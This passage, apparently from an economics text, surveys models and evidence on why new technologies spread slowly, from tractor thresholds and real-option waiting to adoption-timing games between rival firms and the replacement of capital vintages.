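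Given actual prices, wages and quality, the model closely matches the number of tractors from 1910 to 1960, including the S-shape. It does less well for horses, predicting too steep a decline after 1940. Its predictions have a correlation of 0.73 with the actual figures for farm employment and 0.67 for land prices. Manuelli and Seshadri then reran the model, holding one influence fixed at a time. With wages fixed at their 1910 level, it predicts about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s. Fixing quality at its 1910 level causes a severe shortfall, while fixing the price of horses makes hardly any difference.

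The model's fit is less impressive than it looks, because Manuelli and Seshadri chose its parameters to match the stocks of tractors and horses in 1910 and 1960. Only the path between those years is a test. They also adjusted productivity each year to reproduce actual farm output, and used five-year averages of prices and wages, which smooth adoption much as a cost of adjustment would. Their results show that ignorance is not needed to explain the slow spread of the tractor, but do not rule out that some farmers were poorly informed.

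Other studies give reasons to doubt this. Sally Clarke (1991) estimated a threshold model for the Corn Belt and concluded that in 1929, for every farmer who owned a tractor, another should have bought one but had not. Her claim is about individual farmers, so a model with a single representative farm cannot test it. Olmstead and Rhode, in *Reshaping the Landscape*, found that large farms were more likely to adopt tractors and that tractors in turn made farms somewhat larger. Gross (2017), in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, stresses that early tractors could do only a limited range of farm work. An index of average quality may not distinguish a tractor that ploughs a little better from one that can do a new job.

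Manuelli and Seshadri suggest that rising wages and better machines also explain why the diesel locomotive, which first appeared in the United States in 1924, spread only in the 1940s and 1950s. They offer this as an illustration and did not test it.

### What moves the threshold

A threshold model cannot produce delay by itself. If wages, machine prices, quality and farm sizes stayed constant, every farm above the threshold would adopt on the first day and no other farm ever would. The delay comes from the factors that move the threshold, so forecasting diffusion requires forecasting those factors first. Adoption can lower the threshold if manufacturers learn from making more machines, but the model then also needs a theory of learning.

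The model can also reproduce almost any adoption curve if the researcher is free to choose the distribution of z and the path of z*. A good fit therefore supports the model only if the researcher measures both separately, as Pomfret tried to do with farm sizes, wages and machine prices.

Researchers cannot use a list of tractor owners to distinguish rational non-adopters from uninformed ones, because it omits both groups, as well as farmers who hire a neighbour's machine. A better survey would record who uses a tractor, what each farmer knows about it, and the acreage, wages, interest rate and hire charges that determine his break-even point. If thresholds explain the delay, most non-users should be below that point, and a rise in wages should lead some of them to adopt without new information. If ignorance explains it, many non-users should be well above that point, and a demonstration in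 a nearby field should change their minds without a change in prices.

Some farmers would still fit neither explanation. Clarke's Corn Belt farmers may have known that a tractor would pay for itself but been unable to borrow the money to buy one.

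## Improvement and waiting: why progress both speeds and delays adoption

In the threshold model, a technique spreads only while its break-even point keeps falling. Much of that fall comes from the technique's makers, who usually keep improving it long after its launch. Improvements attract users who had no reason to buy the early version, but they also give users who could already profit from it a reason to wait for something better or cheaper.

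### Poor beginnings

Early versions of a technology are often very poor. ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, was more than 100 feet long and relied on 18,000 vacuum tubes, so it was bound to be unreliable. In 1949, Thomas Watson Sr., the president of IBM, saw little demand for computers. Rosenberg, in *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, thinks Watson was not necessarily far wrong about machines like ENIAC. But Watson failed to foresee how much smaller, cheaper and faster computers would become.

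Experts can misjudge how much a technology will improve even within a year. In 1940 a committee of the American National Academy of Sciences dismissed the gas turbine as an aircraft engine because it would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, compared with slightly over one for piston engines. Rosenberg reports that within a year the British were running a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

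Kline and Rosenberg argue in *An Overview of Innovation* that these later improvements can be worth far more than the original invention. Their best evidence is John Enos's 1958 study of four new processes in petroleum refining. Enos found that introducing the processes cut costs by an average of 1.5% a year, and that refiners' later improvements to them cut costs by considerably more. Four successful processes in one industry are a small sample, but the history of electricity generation shows the same pattern. American power stations burned seven pounds of coal per kilowatt-hour in 1910 and less than nine tenths of a pound in the 1960s. This came from many improvements rather than a single invention, as engineers kept raising temperatures and pressures and finding better alloys, boilers and turbines.

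The old technique may improve too, sometimes because its makers now have a competitor. Water power thrived in American industry more than a century after James Watt introduced his improved steam engine. Improvements to the old technique slow adoption of the new one because the threshold depends on the gap between them. In the previous section's example, the threshold for the harvesting machine fell by 10% a year and the takeover time was 22 years. If that whole fall came from cheaper machines, and hand tools now improve as well, so that the labour saved on each acre shrinks by 4% a year, the threshold falls by only 6% a year and the takeover time rises to about 37 years.

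### Learning by doing and learning by using

Makers often find cheaper ways to produce a good as they produce more of it. The economist Kenneth Arrow called this learning by doing. Kline and Rosenberg report that the costs of electric light bulbs and semiconductor components fell to less than a fifth of their original level as total output grew. If each doubling of total output cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls to a fifth after about seven doublings, when total output is roughly 150 times its starting level.

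Users learn too, which Rosenberg called "learning by using". Airlines learn how to maintain a jet engine by flying it, and after ten years its maintenance may cost only 30% of what it did at first. Similarly, hospitals could produce images with CAT and magnetic resonance scanners long before doctors knew how to interpret them reliably, and in the mid-1990s Rosenberg saw the same difficulty with PET scanners, which measure how organs function.

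Learning by doing can make adoption lead to further adoption, but only if costs fall quickly enough. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 farms have bought the harvesting machine because they have more than 90 acres of grain, and that farm sizes follow the previous section's distribution (a median of 30 acres and g = 2). If making another 1,000 machines would cut the yearly cost of owning one by 20%, the threshold would fall to 72 acres. Only about 480 more farms are that large, so the makers could not sell all of the second thousand, and sales would stall unless wages rose or someone redesigned the machine. If the second thousand would cut the cost by 40%, the threshold would fall to 54 acres and about 1,360 more farms would want a machine. A large order from outside the market could then start a run of sales in which each group of buyers makes the machine cheaper for the next.

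Chemists had largely completed the basic research on synthetic rubber before the First World War, but natural rubber was so cheap between the wars that hardly anyone had reason to use the substitute. The Second World War cut off supplies of natural rubber, which justified an investment that commercial buyers would not have paid for. By the end of the war, producers had cut costs enough for many civilian uses. Kline and Rosenberg count jet aircraft, semiconductor manufacturing and the computer among the other techniques that military spending made affordable for ordinary buyers.

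### Falling prices and the timing rule

Buyers who expect a technique to get cheaper may put off a purchase that would already pay. Suppose that a machine costs k dollars and adds B dollars a year to a firm's profit forever, and that the interest rate is r. If the firm waits a year, it loses B. But it keeps its money for another year, which is worth rk in interest, and it pays less for the machine if the price has fallen. It should therefore buy once

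B ≥ rk + the yearly fall in k.

The same rule follows from choosing the best purchase date. Buying in year T is worth

W(T) = (B/r − k(T)) exp(−rT)

today, which is the present value of the benefits minus that of the price. This is a simpler version of the payoff in the models of rivalry surveyed by Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, with the rivals left out. The derivative of W with respect to T is exp(−rT)(rk − B − dk/dt). It is zero when B = rk − dk/dt, and −dk/dt is the rate at which the price is falling.

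If the price falls at a continuous rate of m a year, the firm should buy when B/k reaches r + m. At an interest rate of 10%, a stable price requires a yearly benefit of 10% of the price. A price falling by 30% a year requires 40%. For a machine that now costs $100,000, three firms with different benefits would buy at these times:

| Yearly benefit | Price stays at $100,000 | Price falls by 30% a year |
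|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | At once | At once |
| $20,000 | At once | After 2.3 years |
| $8,000 | Never | After 5.4 years |

The falling price leads the firm that would gain $20,000 a year to wait, but it also leads the firm that would gain $8,000 to buy when it otherwise would not.

A short-sighted firm buys as soon as the benefit covers the interest, when k has fallen to B/r. A firm that foresees further price cuts waits until k is B/(r + m), which takes another ln((r + m)/r)/m years. At 10% interest, the extra wait is 4.6 years if the price falls by 30% a year and 6.9 years if it falls by 10%. It can never exceed 1/r, which is ten years at that interest rate. Foresight therefore delays the adoption curve without flattening it, because the benefit needed to justify a purchase still falls at the rate m.

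Sales can therefore jump when progress stops. If the machine now costs $40,000 and its price is falling by 30% a year, only firms that would gain at least $16,000 a year should buy. Once they learn that the price will fall no further, a gain of $4,000 a year is enough. Conversely, Hoppe cites a 1984 model by Balcer and Lippman in which the announcement of a new discovery can delay adoption of the technology already on sale. A government that funds research into better machines may therefore reduce sales of the present ones for a while.

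Expected improvements in quality can cause longer delays than expected price cuts. Suppose the price stays the same, the yearly benefit from new models grows at rate q, and a firm must keep whichever model it buys. Waiting then raises the benefit in every later year, and the firm should hold out until B/k reaches r²/(r − q). At 10% interest, improvement of 5% a year raises the required benefit from 10% of the price to 20%. If models improve by 10% a year, the firm should never buy. Real firms do buy, because they can replace a machine later and don't expect models to improve at the same rate forever.

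In *On technological expectations* (1983), Rosenberg argued that economists had neglected how expected improvements affect adoption. A firm that ignores a profitable new machine may be behaving sensibly if its managers expect a better one, even though it looks irrational to anyone who assumes the machine will never change. In *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption* (1994), Weiss built a model of firms that expect improvements, tested its predictions and found support for Rosenberg's argument.

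The basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking, may be an example. Its developers had it working in 1949, but by Hoppe's account no major American steel producer adopted it until 1964. Ulrich Doraszelski has suggested that steelmakers were waiting until the furnace was sufficiently advanced. The timing rule gives this idea some support. At 10% interest, a steady fall in price could explain at most ten of the fifteen years. Either the furnace was not profitable for American producers at first, or they expected a better furnace as well as a cheaper one, or something other than expectations held them back, but we cannot tell which from the length of the lag.

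### The option to wait

A firm has a further reason to delay if it does not know what the machine will earn and cannot get its money back. A steel plant can only make steel, so if demand for steel falls, the plant loses resale value just when its owner would like to sell. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, illustrates the problem with a factory that costs $800 to build and makes one widget a year forever at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there.

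At 10% interest, a factory built today would bring in revenue with an expected present value of $1,100, for an expected profit of $300. But a firm that waits a year, and builds only if the price rises, has an expected profit of $386 in today's money. It gives up the first year's $100 in revenue, but saves $72.73 in interest on the building cost and avoids an expected loss of $113.64 from owning a factory when widgets sell for only $50. Building at once would be more profitable only if the factory cost less than $642.

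The firm is like someone who holds a call option, the right to buy a share at a fixed price at a later date. Building the factory uses up the option, so the option's value is part of the cost of building. The firm would still wait even if it were indifferent to risk and cared only about its average profit.

McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out the best moment to invest when a project's value changes all the time, and Avinash Dixit and Pindyck later wrote a textbook on the approach. Suppose that a project costs I and is now worth V, and that the firm plans to invest when the value first reaches a target C. It will then gain C − I, but at an unknown date, so it has to discount the gain. If the value follows a random walk in percentage terms, each dollar of the gain is worth (V/C)^β today, where

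β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √([(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²).

Here σ is the volatility, the standard deviation of the yearly percentage changes in the project's value. The payout yield δ is the yearly income from the project as a share of its value, which the firm goes without while it waits. The firm should choose C to make (C − I)(V/C)^β as large as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives C = β(C − I), so the best target is

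V* = I β/(β − 1).

With an interest rate of 4%, a payout yield of 4% and a volatility of 20%, r − δ is zero and 2r/σ² is 2. Then β = 1/2 + √2.25 = 2, and the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. Take a project that costs $1 million and is worth exactly that today. A plan to invest when its value reaches $2 million is worth $250,000, compared with about $222,000 for a plan to invest at either $1.5 million or $3 million. Under the textbook rule of investing as soon as value covers cost, the firm would invest today for no net gain and lose the $250,000 that waiting is worth.

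The required value depends heavily on the assumptions. In these cases the interest rate is always 4%:

| Volatility | Payout yield | β | Required value divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 3.37 | 1.42 |
| 20% | 4% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 30% | 4% | 1.57 | 2.76 |
| 20% | 8% | 3.56 | 1.39 |

Pindyck considers volatilities of 20% and 30% conservative for many projects. Higher volatility raises the target value for a purchase, but it does not always delay the purchase, because a more volatile value can also reach a high level sooner.

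He illustrates this with oil companies in the mid-1980s, when oil prices fell and future prices became more uncertain. The companies spent less on developing oilfields, which the lower price alone could explain. But they also paid more than ever for offshore leases, which are options to develop a field later, and this is hard to explain without the value of waiting. The example covers only one episode in one industry, and it concerns oilfields rather than a new technique.

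Evidence on new techniques is more ambiguous. Mansfield found that innovations spread more slowly when they required a larger investment. This fits the theory, but a large investment may be reversible, and it may slow adoption because it is hard to finance. A proper test would compare firms that are considering the same technique under the same uncertainty but differ in how much of their money they could recover.

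Rosenberg raises a more basic doubt about the formula, which needs a value for σ. He argues that people facing a really new technique often have no useful probabilities. His example is the laser, which Bell Labs' patent lawyers at first refused to patent because light waves had never mattered to communications. The laser became vital to telephone networks only in combination with optical fibre. Nobody could have estimated a standard deviation for that outcome in advance, so the option formula suits a new power station better than a new kind of device.

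### Waiting for evidence

In McDonald and Siegel's model, the value of the project keeps changing. Jensen (1982), in *Adoption and diffusion of an innovation of uncertain profitability*, studied a firm that learns over time about an innovation whose quality is fixed but unknown.

As Hoppe sets out the model, adoption costs K and brings in either a high revenue or a low one. The probability of the high revenue is θ₁ if the innovation is good and θ₀ if it is bad. On average, adoption makes a profit in the good case and a loss in the bad one. In each period the firm receives a free piece of evidence, which is favourable with the same probability, θ₁ or θ₀. If the firm starts with a belief g that the innovation is good, and k of the first n pieces of evidence are favourable, its belief becomes

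p = 1 / (1 + (θ₀/θ₁)^k × ((1 − θ₀)/(1 − θ₁))^(n − k) × (1 − g)/g).

Jensen proved that there is a single critical belief, p*. The firm should wait while its belief, p, is below p* and adopt as soon as p reaches p*.

Suppose θ₁ = 0.8 and θ₀ = 0.4. A favourable report then doubles the odds that the innovation is good, and an unfavourable one cuts them to a third. If p* is 80%, or odds of four to one, a firm that starts at 20% needs four favourable reports in a row. If one unfavourable report arrives before then, it needs six favourable ones in total. A firm that starts at 50% needs only two in a row. The two firms could earn the same profit and read the same reports but adopt at different times because one began with more doubts. Jensen's model therefore produces gradual diffusion without differences in farm size, wages or access to news.

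When evidence is free, every firm eventually adopts a good innovation, though it may also adopt a bad one after a run of misleading reports. *Information Acquisition and the Adoption of New Technology* (McCardle, 1985) analyses the case in which evidence costs money. The firm then also has a lower critical belief, at which it stops gathering evidence and rejects the innovation. A few early failures can therefore lead it to reject a good innovation permanently.

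Better information does not always speed adoption either. Hoppe describes later work in which Jensen found that a firm with a greater capacity to gather and evaluate evidence learns faster but also sets a stricter standard for adopting, which tends to make it adopt later. Such a firm has more reason to wait because it learns more in each month of waiting.

### When waiting loses its value

All these reasons for delay assume that a firm cannot reverse its decision to adopt. McDonald and Siegel note that uncertainty would give no reason to wait if the firm could always recover its costs. Renting comes close to this, because a firm can return a rented machine if demand falls, so it does not need the project to be worth twice its cost.

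However, renting does not protect users from falling prices. The owner of a machine that loses 30% of its value each year has to charge for that loss as well as for interest, so at 10% interest the annual rent is 40% of the current price, the same figure as in the timing rule. Pindyck also counts the costs of hiring and training workers as partly irreversible, so a firm that rents a machine and retrains its staff to use it may not recover all of its training costs if it returns the machine. Even equipment that many industries can use, such as computers and office furniture, sells for well below its original price when nearly new, partly because buyers suspect that second-hand items are defective.

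Cheap trials also weaken the case for waiting, especially when a firm can learn about a technique only by using it. Suppose a new process has a 20% chance of earning a firm $1 million and an 80% chance of losing it $500,000. Adopting it outright has an expected loss of $200,000. But if a $50,000 trial would reveal whether the process is profitable, running the trial and adopting only if it is has an expected gain of $150,000. If no outside evidence will arrive, waiting only delays this gain. If the firm can watch a competitor's trial for free, it may prefer to let the competitor go first.

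Farmers could try hybrid corn at little expense and easily give it up, so a theory based on irreversible investment cannot explain why some in Iowa waited ten years to adopt it. Jensen's model explains the delay better, because a farmer who began with strong doubts would need to see several good harvests, his own or his neighbours', before changing his mind.

Rivals can give a firm other reasons not to wait. If a market has room for only one firm, a firm that waits may find the place taken. Pindyck accepts that a firm that cannot delay should follow the ordinary rule and invest when value covers cost. McDonald and Siegel consider a project that could suddenly become worthless, for instance because a competitor launches something better. In the example with a volatility of 20%, adding a 5% annual chance of such a loss, with no other trend in the project's value, lowers the value required to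 invest from twice the cost to 1.6 times.

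## Games of adoption timing: when rivals' choices set the date

Among close competitors, the benefit of a new machine depends partly on who else has one. A firm that cuts its costs before its rivals can lower its price and take their customers. Once they have cut their costs too, competition forces the firms to pass much of the saving on to buyers. Each firm's best date to adopt depends on the dates its rivals choose, so economists analyse the choice as a game.

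Hospitals and banks both show this effect on rivals. Horn, Sacarny and Zhou, in *Technology Adoption and Market Allocation*, found that a hospital that bought a surgical robot attracted more prostate cancer patients. The total number of patients in the market rose by less, so some of them must have come from other hospitals. Hannan and McDowell (1990), in *The Impact of Technology Adoption on Market Structure*, found that American banks had some success using cash machines to win customers from competitors.

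### Two firms that fix their dates in advance

Reinganum's *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981) models two identical firms that learn of a cost-saving innovation on the same day. Both know what it is worth, and the cost of adopting it falls over time. At the start, each firm commits to an adoption date it cannot change.

Let each firm earn π₀ a year while both use the old technique and π₂ once both use the new one. If only one firm has adopted, that firm (the leader) earns π_L and the other (the follower) earns π_F. As Hoppe sets out the model, π_L > π₂ > π₀ > π_F, and

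π_L − π₀ > π₂ − π_F.

The second condition means that adoption adds more to the leader's profit than to the follower's.

Suppose π₀ is $4 million, π_L is $10 million, π_F is $2 million and π₂ is $5 million. The leader then gains $6 million a year by adopting, and the follower gains $3 million. Adoption costs $100 million at first, and the cost falls at a continuous rate of 10% a year. The interest rate is also 10%. By the timing rule in the previous section, a firm should adopt when the cost has fallen to five times its yearly gain. The leader therefore adopts at a cost of $30 million, after 12 years, and the follower at a cost of $15 million, after 19 years.

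Neither firm can do better by changing only its own date, so the two dates form a Nash equilibrium. The present value of future profits minus the cost of adoption is $41.5 million for the leader and $36.3 million for the follower. The model does not determine which firm leads.

Adoption can therefore be gradual even if every firm is identical and fully informed. In *Market structure and the diffusion of new technology* (1981), Reinganum showed that this remains true with infinitely many firms. But Quirmbach (1986), in *The Diffusion of New Technology and the Market for an Innovation*, showed that firms adopt in sequence because each later adopter gains less and so waits for a lower cost, whether or not firms behave strategically.

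### The race to move first

Fixed dates are plausible if firms must order equipment years ahead or cannot see what rivals are doing. In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) instead analysed firms that see a rival's move at once and can respond.

Suppose the leader adopts in year T and the follower in year S, which is still year 19. If k(t) is the cost of adoption in year t, the values of leading and following are

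L(T) = [π₀(1 − exp(−rT)) + π_L(exp(−rT) − exp(−rS)) + π₂ exp(−rS)]/r − k(T) exp(−rT)

F(T) = [π₀(1 − exp(−rT)) + π_F(exp(−rT) − exp(−rS)) + π₂ exp(−rS)]/r − k(S) exp(−rS).

The terms in square brackets cover profits before the leader adopts, between the two adoptions, and after both. In the example, they give these values in millions of dollars:

| Year in which the leader adopts | Value of leading | Value of following |
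|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 22.1 | 27.4 |
| 4.3 | 29.3 | 29.3 |
| 8.0 | 39.3 | 33.3 |
| 12.0 | 41.5 | 36.3 |

If one firm plans to adopt in year 12, its rival can adopt a day earlier and get almost $41.5 million instead of $36.3 million. The first firm can foresee this and plan to adopt even earlier. The same reasoning applies to every date at which leading is worth more than following. Before year 4.3, each firm would prefer to let the other lead, so one firm adopts in year 4.3 and the other in year 19.

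Adopting early to forestall a rival is called preemption, and the resulting equality between the two firms' values is called rent equalisation. The leader in this race pays $65 million for equipment that would have cost $30 million if bought less than eight years later. Each firm ends up with $29.3 million, compared with the $40 million it would have had if the innovation had never existed.

Preemption brings the first adoption forward by almost eight years but does not change the date of the second. The gap between them grows from 7 years to nearly 15, so a researcher who timed diffusion from first use would conclude that preemption had slowed diffusion.

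Other assumptions weaken the race. According to Hoppe, Kenneth Hendricks found in 1992 that the first adoption tends to come later if firms are unsure of each other's ability to innovate. Fudenberg and Tirole themselves showed that rent equalisation need not hold with more than two firms. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014), in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, found that with more firms, several may invest at the same time.

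### Waiting together

Fudenberg and Tirole also found that both firms may adopt together at a late date. If they do, each firm's profit rises only from $4 million to $5 million a year. The best date for them to adopt together is year 30, when the cost has fallen to $5 million, and waiting until then is worth $40.3 million to each.

With the numbers above, this arrangement would fail, because a firm that expected its rival to wait could adopt in year 12 and get $41.5 million. If the leader's profit were $8 million a year instead of $10 million, the best date for adopting first would be year 16. Adopting then would be worth only $39.5 million, so neither firm would have a reason to move early. Late joint adoption is an equilibrium whenever adopting first at the best date for doing so is worth no more than adopting together at the best joint date.

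The firms need no agreement to wait. After year 19, the cost is low enough for a follower to respond at once, so adopting first would give a firm no time alone with the new technique. But the race is also an equilibrium. If each firm expects the other to preempt, one adopts in year 8 and both end up with $33.3 million. Both would prefer to wait, but the assumptions about costs and profits do not determine which outcome occurs.

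Uncertain demand can remove the race to adopt first. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* models two firms that can invest repeatedly in a growing market. Joint adoption is the only equilibrium if demand is volatile enough, because waiting is then highly valuable.

### Rank, stock and order effects in British engineering

Karshenas and Stoneman (1990), in *Rank, Stock, Order and Epidemic Effects in the Diffusion of New Process Technologies*, tested these ideas against the epidemic and probit models. They distinguish four reasons why firms adopt at different dates:

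- Rank effects come from a firm's own traits, such as its size, as in the probit model.
- Stock effects come from the number of firms already using the technique. As more firms adopt, the industry's price falls and adoption becomes less profitable for the rest, as in Reinganum's model.
- Order effects come from a firm's place in the queue. Early adopters may get the best sites or hire the few workers with the right skills, so a firm that expects many others to adopt soon has a reason to hurry.
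- Epidemic effects come from information that spreads as use spreads.

The technique was the computer numerically controlled machine tool, which cuts metal under computer control. A 1981 survey provided adoption dates for 1,056 British engineering and metalworking establishments in nine industries. The first adopted it in 1968, and 267 had adopted it by the end of 1980.

Karshenas and Stoneman estimated the hazard rate, which is the chance that an establishment that has not yet adopted will do so in the next short interval. In their preferred version it is

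h(t) = α t^(α − 1) exp(Xβ),

where t is the number of years since 1968, or since the establishment opened if that was later. X contains the measured influences, including size, the price of the tools, the number of previous adopters and the number about to adopt, and β contains their weights. If these influences explained everything, α would be 1. A value above 1 means that adoption becomes more likely with time for some other reason, which Karshenas and Stoneman interpret as the spread of information.

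Larger establishments adopted sooner. In the whole sample, an extra 100 employees raised the estimated hazard rate by about 5% when the other influences were at their average values. Establishments adopted sooner when their industry's output was growing, and later when the price of the tools was about to fall. The estimate of α was 3.8, so with the other influences unchanged, the hazard rate was seven times as high in year ten as in year five.

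Karshenas and Stoneman found no stock effect. Adoption became more likely as the number of previous adopters grew, the opposite of what Reinganum's model predicts. The evidence for an order effect was weak. The effect appeared when they treated all the establishments as one industry, but when they counted adopters separately in each of the nine industries, the estimate had the wrong sign for 70% of establishments.

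This is stronger evidence against a strong stock effect than for learning. The tools may have improved in ways that their price did not reflect, which would also make adoption more likely each year and could hide a stock effect. Karshenas and Stoneman call leaving out such supply-side influences their major omission. The games also concern firms that take each other's customers, and the establishments in each industry were not necessarily close competitors.

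The survey also missed establishments that had closed before 1981. Karshenas and Stoneman considered this harmless because, among adopters, the date of adoption did not predict closure over the next five years. But in their data, 29% of non-adopters closed in that period, compared with 19% of adopters. If the difference was similar in the 1970s, the survey missed a larger share of non-adopters than of adopters and made diffusion look faster than it was.

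### How much of the effect is preemption

Competition can bring adoption forward even without a race. If the two firms in the example had a common owner who kept prices and output as they were, one adoption would raise their combined profit from $8 million to $12 million a year, and the owner would wait until the cost fell to $20 million, in year 16. A second adoption would lower combined profit to $10 million, so the owner would never pay for it. Independent firms with fixed dates adopt in years 12 and 19 because each ignores the profit it takes from the other, which is known as the business-stealing effect. Preemption moves the first adoption further forward, from year 12 to year 4.3.

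Preemption is the larger effect in this example, but the smaller one in the best-known study of hospital scanners, Schmidt-Dengler's *The Timing of New Technology Adoption: The Case of MRI* (2006). Schmidt-Dengler used data on when American hospitals bought magnetic resonance imaging scanners to estimate their costs and profits, then simulated different forms of competition. Competition changed adoption dates substantially, mostly through business stealing, while preemption accounted for a "significant but small share". The estimate depends on the model, because nobody can observe when a hospital would have adopted without the threat of preemption.

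*Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion* finds a larger effect in the opening of drive-in cinemas across the United States between 1945 and 1957. In theory, opening early can deter a rival only in a mid-sized market, because in small and large markets the eventual number of cinemas is fairly clear from the start. The data fit this prediction. In the estimated model, strategic motives raise the number of early entrants in mid-sized markets by as much as 50% but do not change the number of cinemas in the long run. This supports the idea that preemption mainly affects who moves early, though opening a cinema is a different decision from replacing equipment in an existing business.

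The evidence on cash machines is harder to interpret. Hannan and McDowell (1987) found that a bank was more likely to adopt them after its rivals had. The bank might be losing customers to those rivals or learning from them, or high local wages might make the machines attractive to every bank in town.

If losing customers is the reason, it may be wrong to assume that a bank that follows gains less than the leader. Suppose the firm left behind in the example lost $2 million a year instead of earning $2 million. Adopting would then raise its profit by $7 million a year, more than the $6 million the leader gained, and its rival's adoption would give it a reason to hurry. *The Role of Hospital and Market Characteristics in Invasive Cardiac Service Diffusion* provides some evidence of both forces in American hospitals from 1996 to 2014. Hospitals were more likely to add a heart procedure if competitors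 did, and less likely if more of the nearby population could already get it at another hospital. The first effect was stronger, so hospitals tended to duplicate services rather than extend them to new places.

Some evidence also suggests that early adopters gain an advantage. *Rewards to Investors in Innovative Information Technology Applications* compares 2,534 American banks from 1971 to 1983. Banks that adopted cash machines in 1971–73 gained market share and kept it for a long time, but those that adopted in 1974–79 did not. This looks like an order effect, although the earliest adopters may also have been better run.

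### When competition slows adoption

More competitors do not necessarily mean faster adoption. Hannan and McDowell (1984), in *The Determinants of Technology Adoption*, found that banks adopted cash machines sooner in local markets where a few banks had most of the business. Karshenas and Stoneman found that concentration had no effect on the adoption of machine tools. However, they measured concentration by the five largest firms' share of a national industry, which may be a poor measure of how closely any two engineering firms compete.

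Competition may speed up adoption when a firm can take customers from slower rivals, but these findings do not support a general rule that it does. When there are fewer firms, each may keep more of the gain from lower costs, which encourages adoption. But they may also find it easier to cooperate to protect the profits from their existing equipment. Quirmbach found that a joint venture of users adopts more slowly than firms that decide separately.

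Competitors can also delay each other if nobody knows whether the technique works. In Hoppe's 2000 model, the first adoption reveals to everyone whether the innovation is good. The leader bears the whole risk, and the follower adopts only if the leader succeeds. The firms still race to adopt first if success is likely enough, but otherwise each prefers to wait for the other to adopt.

Suppose that in the original example, where the leader earns $10 million, the innovation has only an even chance of raising profits at all. Leading is then worth less than following at every date, and the first adoption happens in year 37, when the cost has fallen to $2.5 million, rather than in year 4.3, as it did when success was certain. The firms are better off, since each expects about $40.1 million instead of $29.3 million, but their customers wait more than thirty years longer for cheaper production.

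## Capital vintages: why old equipment stays in use

A firm that already owns working equipment has less to gain from a new technique than a firm that owns none. Its old machines may be expensive to run, but it has already paid for them, so a new machine is worth buying only if it saves enough in running costs to cover its price. Economists call equipment built at one date a capital vintage, because it uses the technique of that date until someone scraps it.

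### Salter's rule

In 1960 the economist W. E. G. Salter analysed when owners should replace old plants. His rule is that an existing plant is worth running while its operating cost is below the full cost, capital included, of a new one. Suppose an old plant costs $8 a unit to run, counting labour, energy and materials. A new plant would cost $5 a unit to run and another $4 a unit in capital costs, meaning interest on the money spent building it and the value it loses each year. Replacing the old plant would save $3 a unit in operating costs but add $4 in capital costs, so the owner should keep it.

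The price paid for the old plant doesn't affect whether to keep running it, because the owner cannot get that money back. If its capital cost was also $4 a unit, its full cost was $12, so a firm that needs more capacity should build the new type for $9 a unit and keep the old plant open.

Replacement becomes worthwhile if the full cost of the new plant falls by more than $1, or about 11%, whether through lower running costs or lower capital costs. Higher wages can have the same effect if the old plant uses more labour. If labour accounts for $4 of the old plant's running cost and $2 of the new one's, a 50% rise in wages brings both totals to $10, and any further rise makes replacement worthwhile. So can a major overhaul. If the old plant needed repairs worth $1.50 a unit, keeping it would cost $9.50, compared with $9 for the new one.

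The same rule holds when different firms own the plants. Førsund and Hjalmarsson (2008), in *Dynamic Analysis of Structural Change and Productivity Measurement*, explain it using the quasi-rent, the price of the product minus the running cost of making it. A firm builds a plant only if it expects the price to cover running and capital costs, but keeps a plant open as long as the quasi-rent is positive. In the example, firms add new plants whenever the price is above $9, so in a growing market the price settles near $9 and the old plant earns $1 a unit. Once the full cost of production in a new plant falls below $8 a unit, competition pushes the price below $8 and the old plant closes, even if its owner never considered replacing it.

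If the full cost of new plants falls by 2% a year, the old plant closes after about six years. A plant built today, with a running cost of $5, closes after about 29 years, or about 15 if costs fall by 4% a year. The actual difference between these two lifetimes is somewhat smaller, because faster progress makes new plants lose value sooner and so raises their capital cost. Plants of many ages can therefore compete at the same time, and a wide gap between the best plants and the average is not in itself a sign of bad management.

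### How fast the stock turns over

Suppose equipment lasts N years, its ages are evenly spread, and firms adopt the new technique only when equipment wears out. They replace 1/N of the stock each year. The new technique's share reaches half after N/2 years, and its takeover time is 0.8N, or 32 years for equipment that lasts 40. The share rises in a straight line because every replacement uses the new technique from the first day. An S-curve would appear if firms began choosing the technique at different dates, for any of the reasons in the earlier sections.

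Growth speeds this up, because new capacity doesn't have to wait for old equipment to wear out. So does early scrapping. Let total capacity grow at a rate g, with all the extra capacity using the new technique, and let owners scrap a further fraction e of the surviving old equipment each year. The old technique's share after t years is then

1 − s = (1 − t/N) exp(−(g + e)t).

The first factor is the part of the original stock that has not worn out. The second covers early scrapping and the growth of the industry around what remains. Setting the share to one half gives these times:

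| Growth plus early scrapping, per year | Years to 50% if equipment lasts 20 years | Years to 50% if equipment lasts 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 2% | 8.2 | 13.7 |
| 5% | 6.3 | 8.9 |
| 10% | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| 15% | 3.4 | 3.9 |

In an industry that isn't growing, doubling the life of the equipment doubles the delay. At 15% growth it adds only half a year.

The durability of equipment should affect the share of output made with a new technology much more than the share of firms using it, because a firm can install one new machine decades before it scraps the last old one. This may explain the apparent conflict with Mansfield's study of twelve innovations, which counted the firms that had begun to use each innovation and found that neither the durability of equipment nor the growth of firms helped to explain how fast it spread.

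### The basic oxygen furnace

Steelmaking is a better test because output figures are available. In the early 1950s most steel came from open hearth furnaces, which took six to eight hours to refine a batch. The basic oxygen furnace blows oxygen into the molten iron and takes less than an hour. Voest, an Austrian steelmaker, was the first to use it commercially, in 1952, according to Maly's *Company Size, Age and Innovation Activity in the Steel Industry* (1987).

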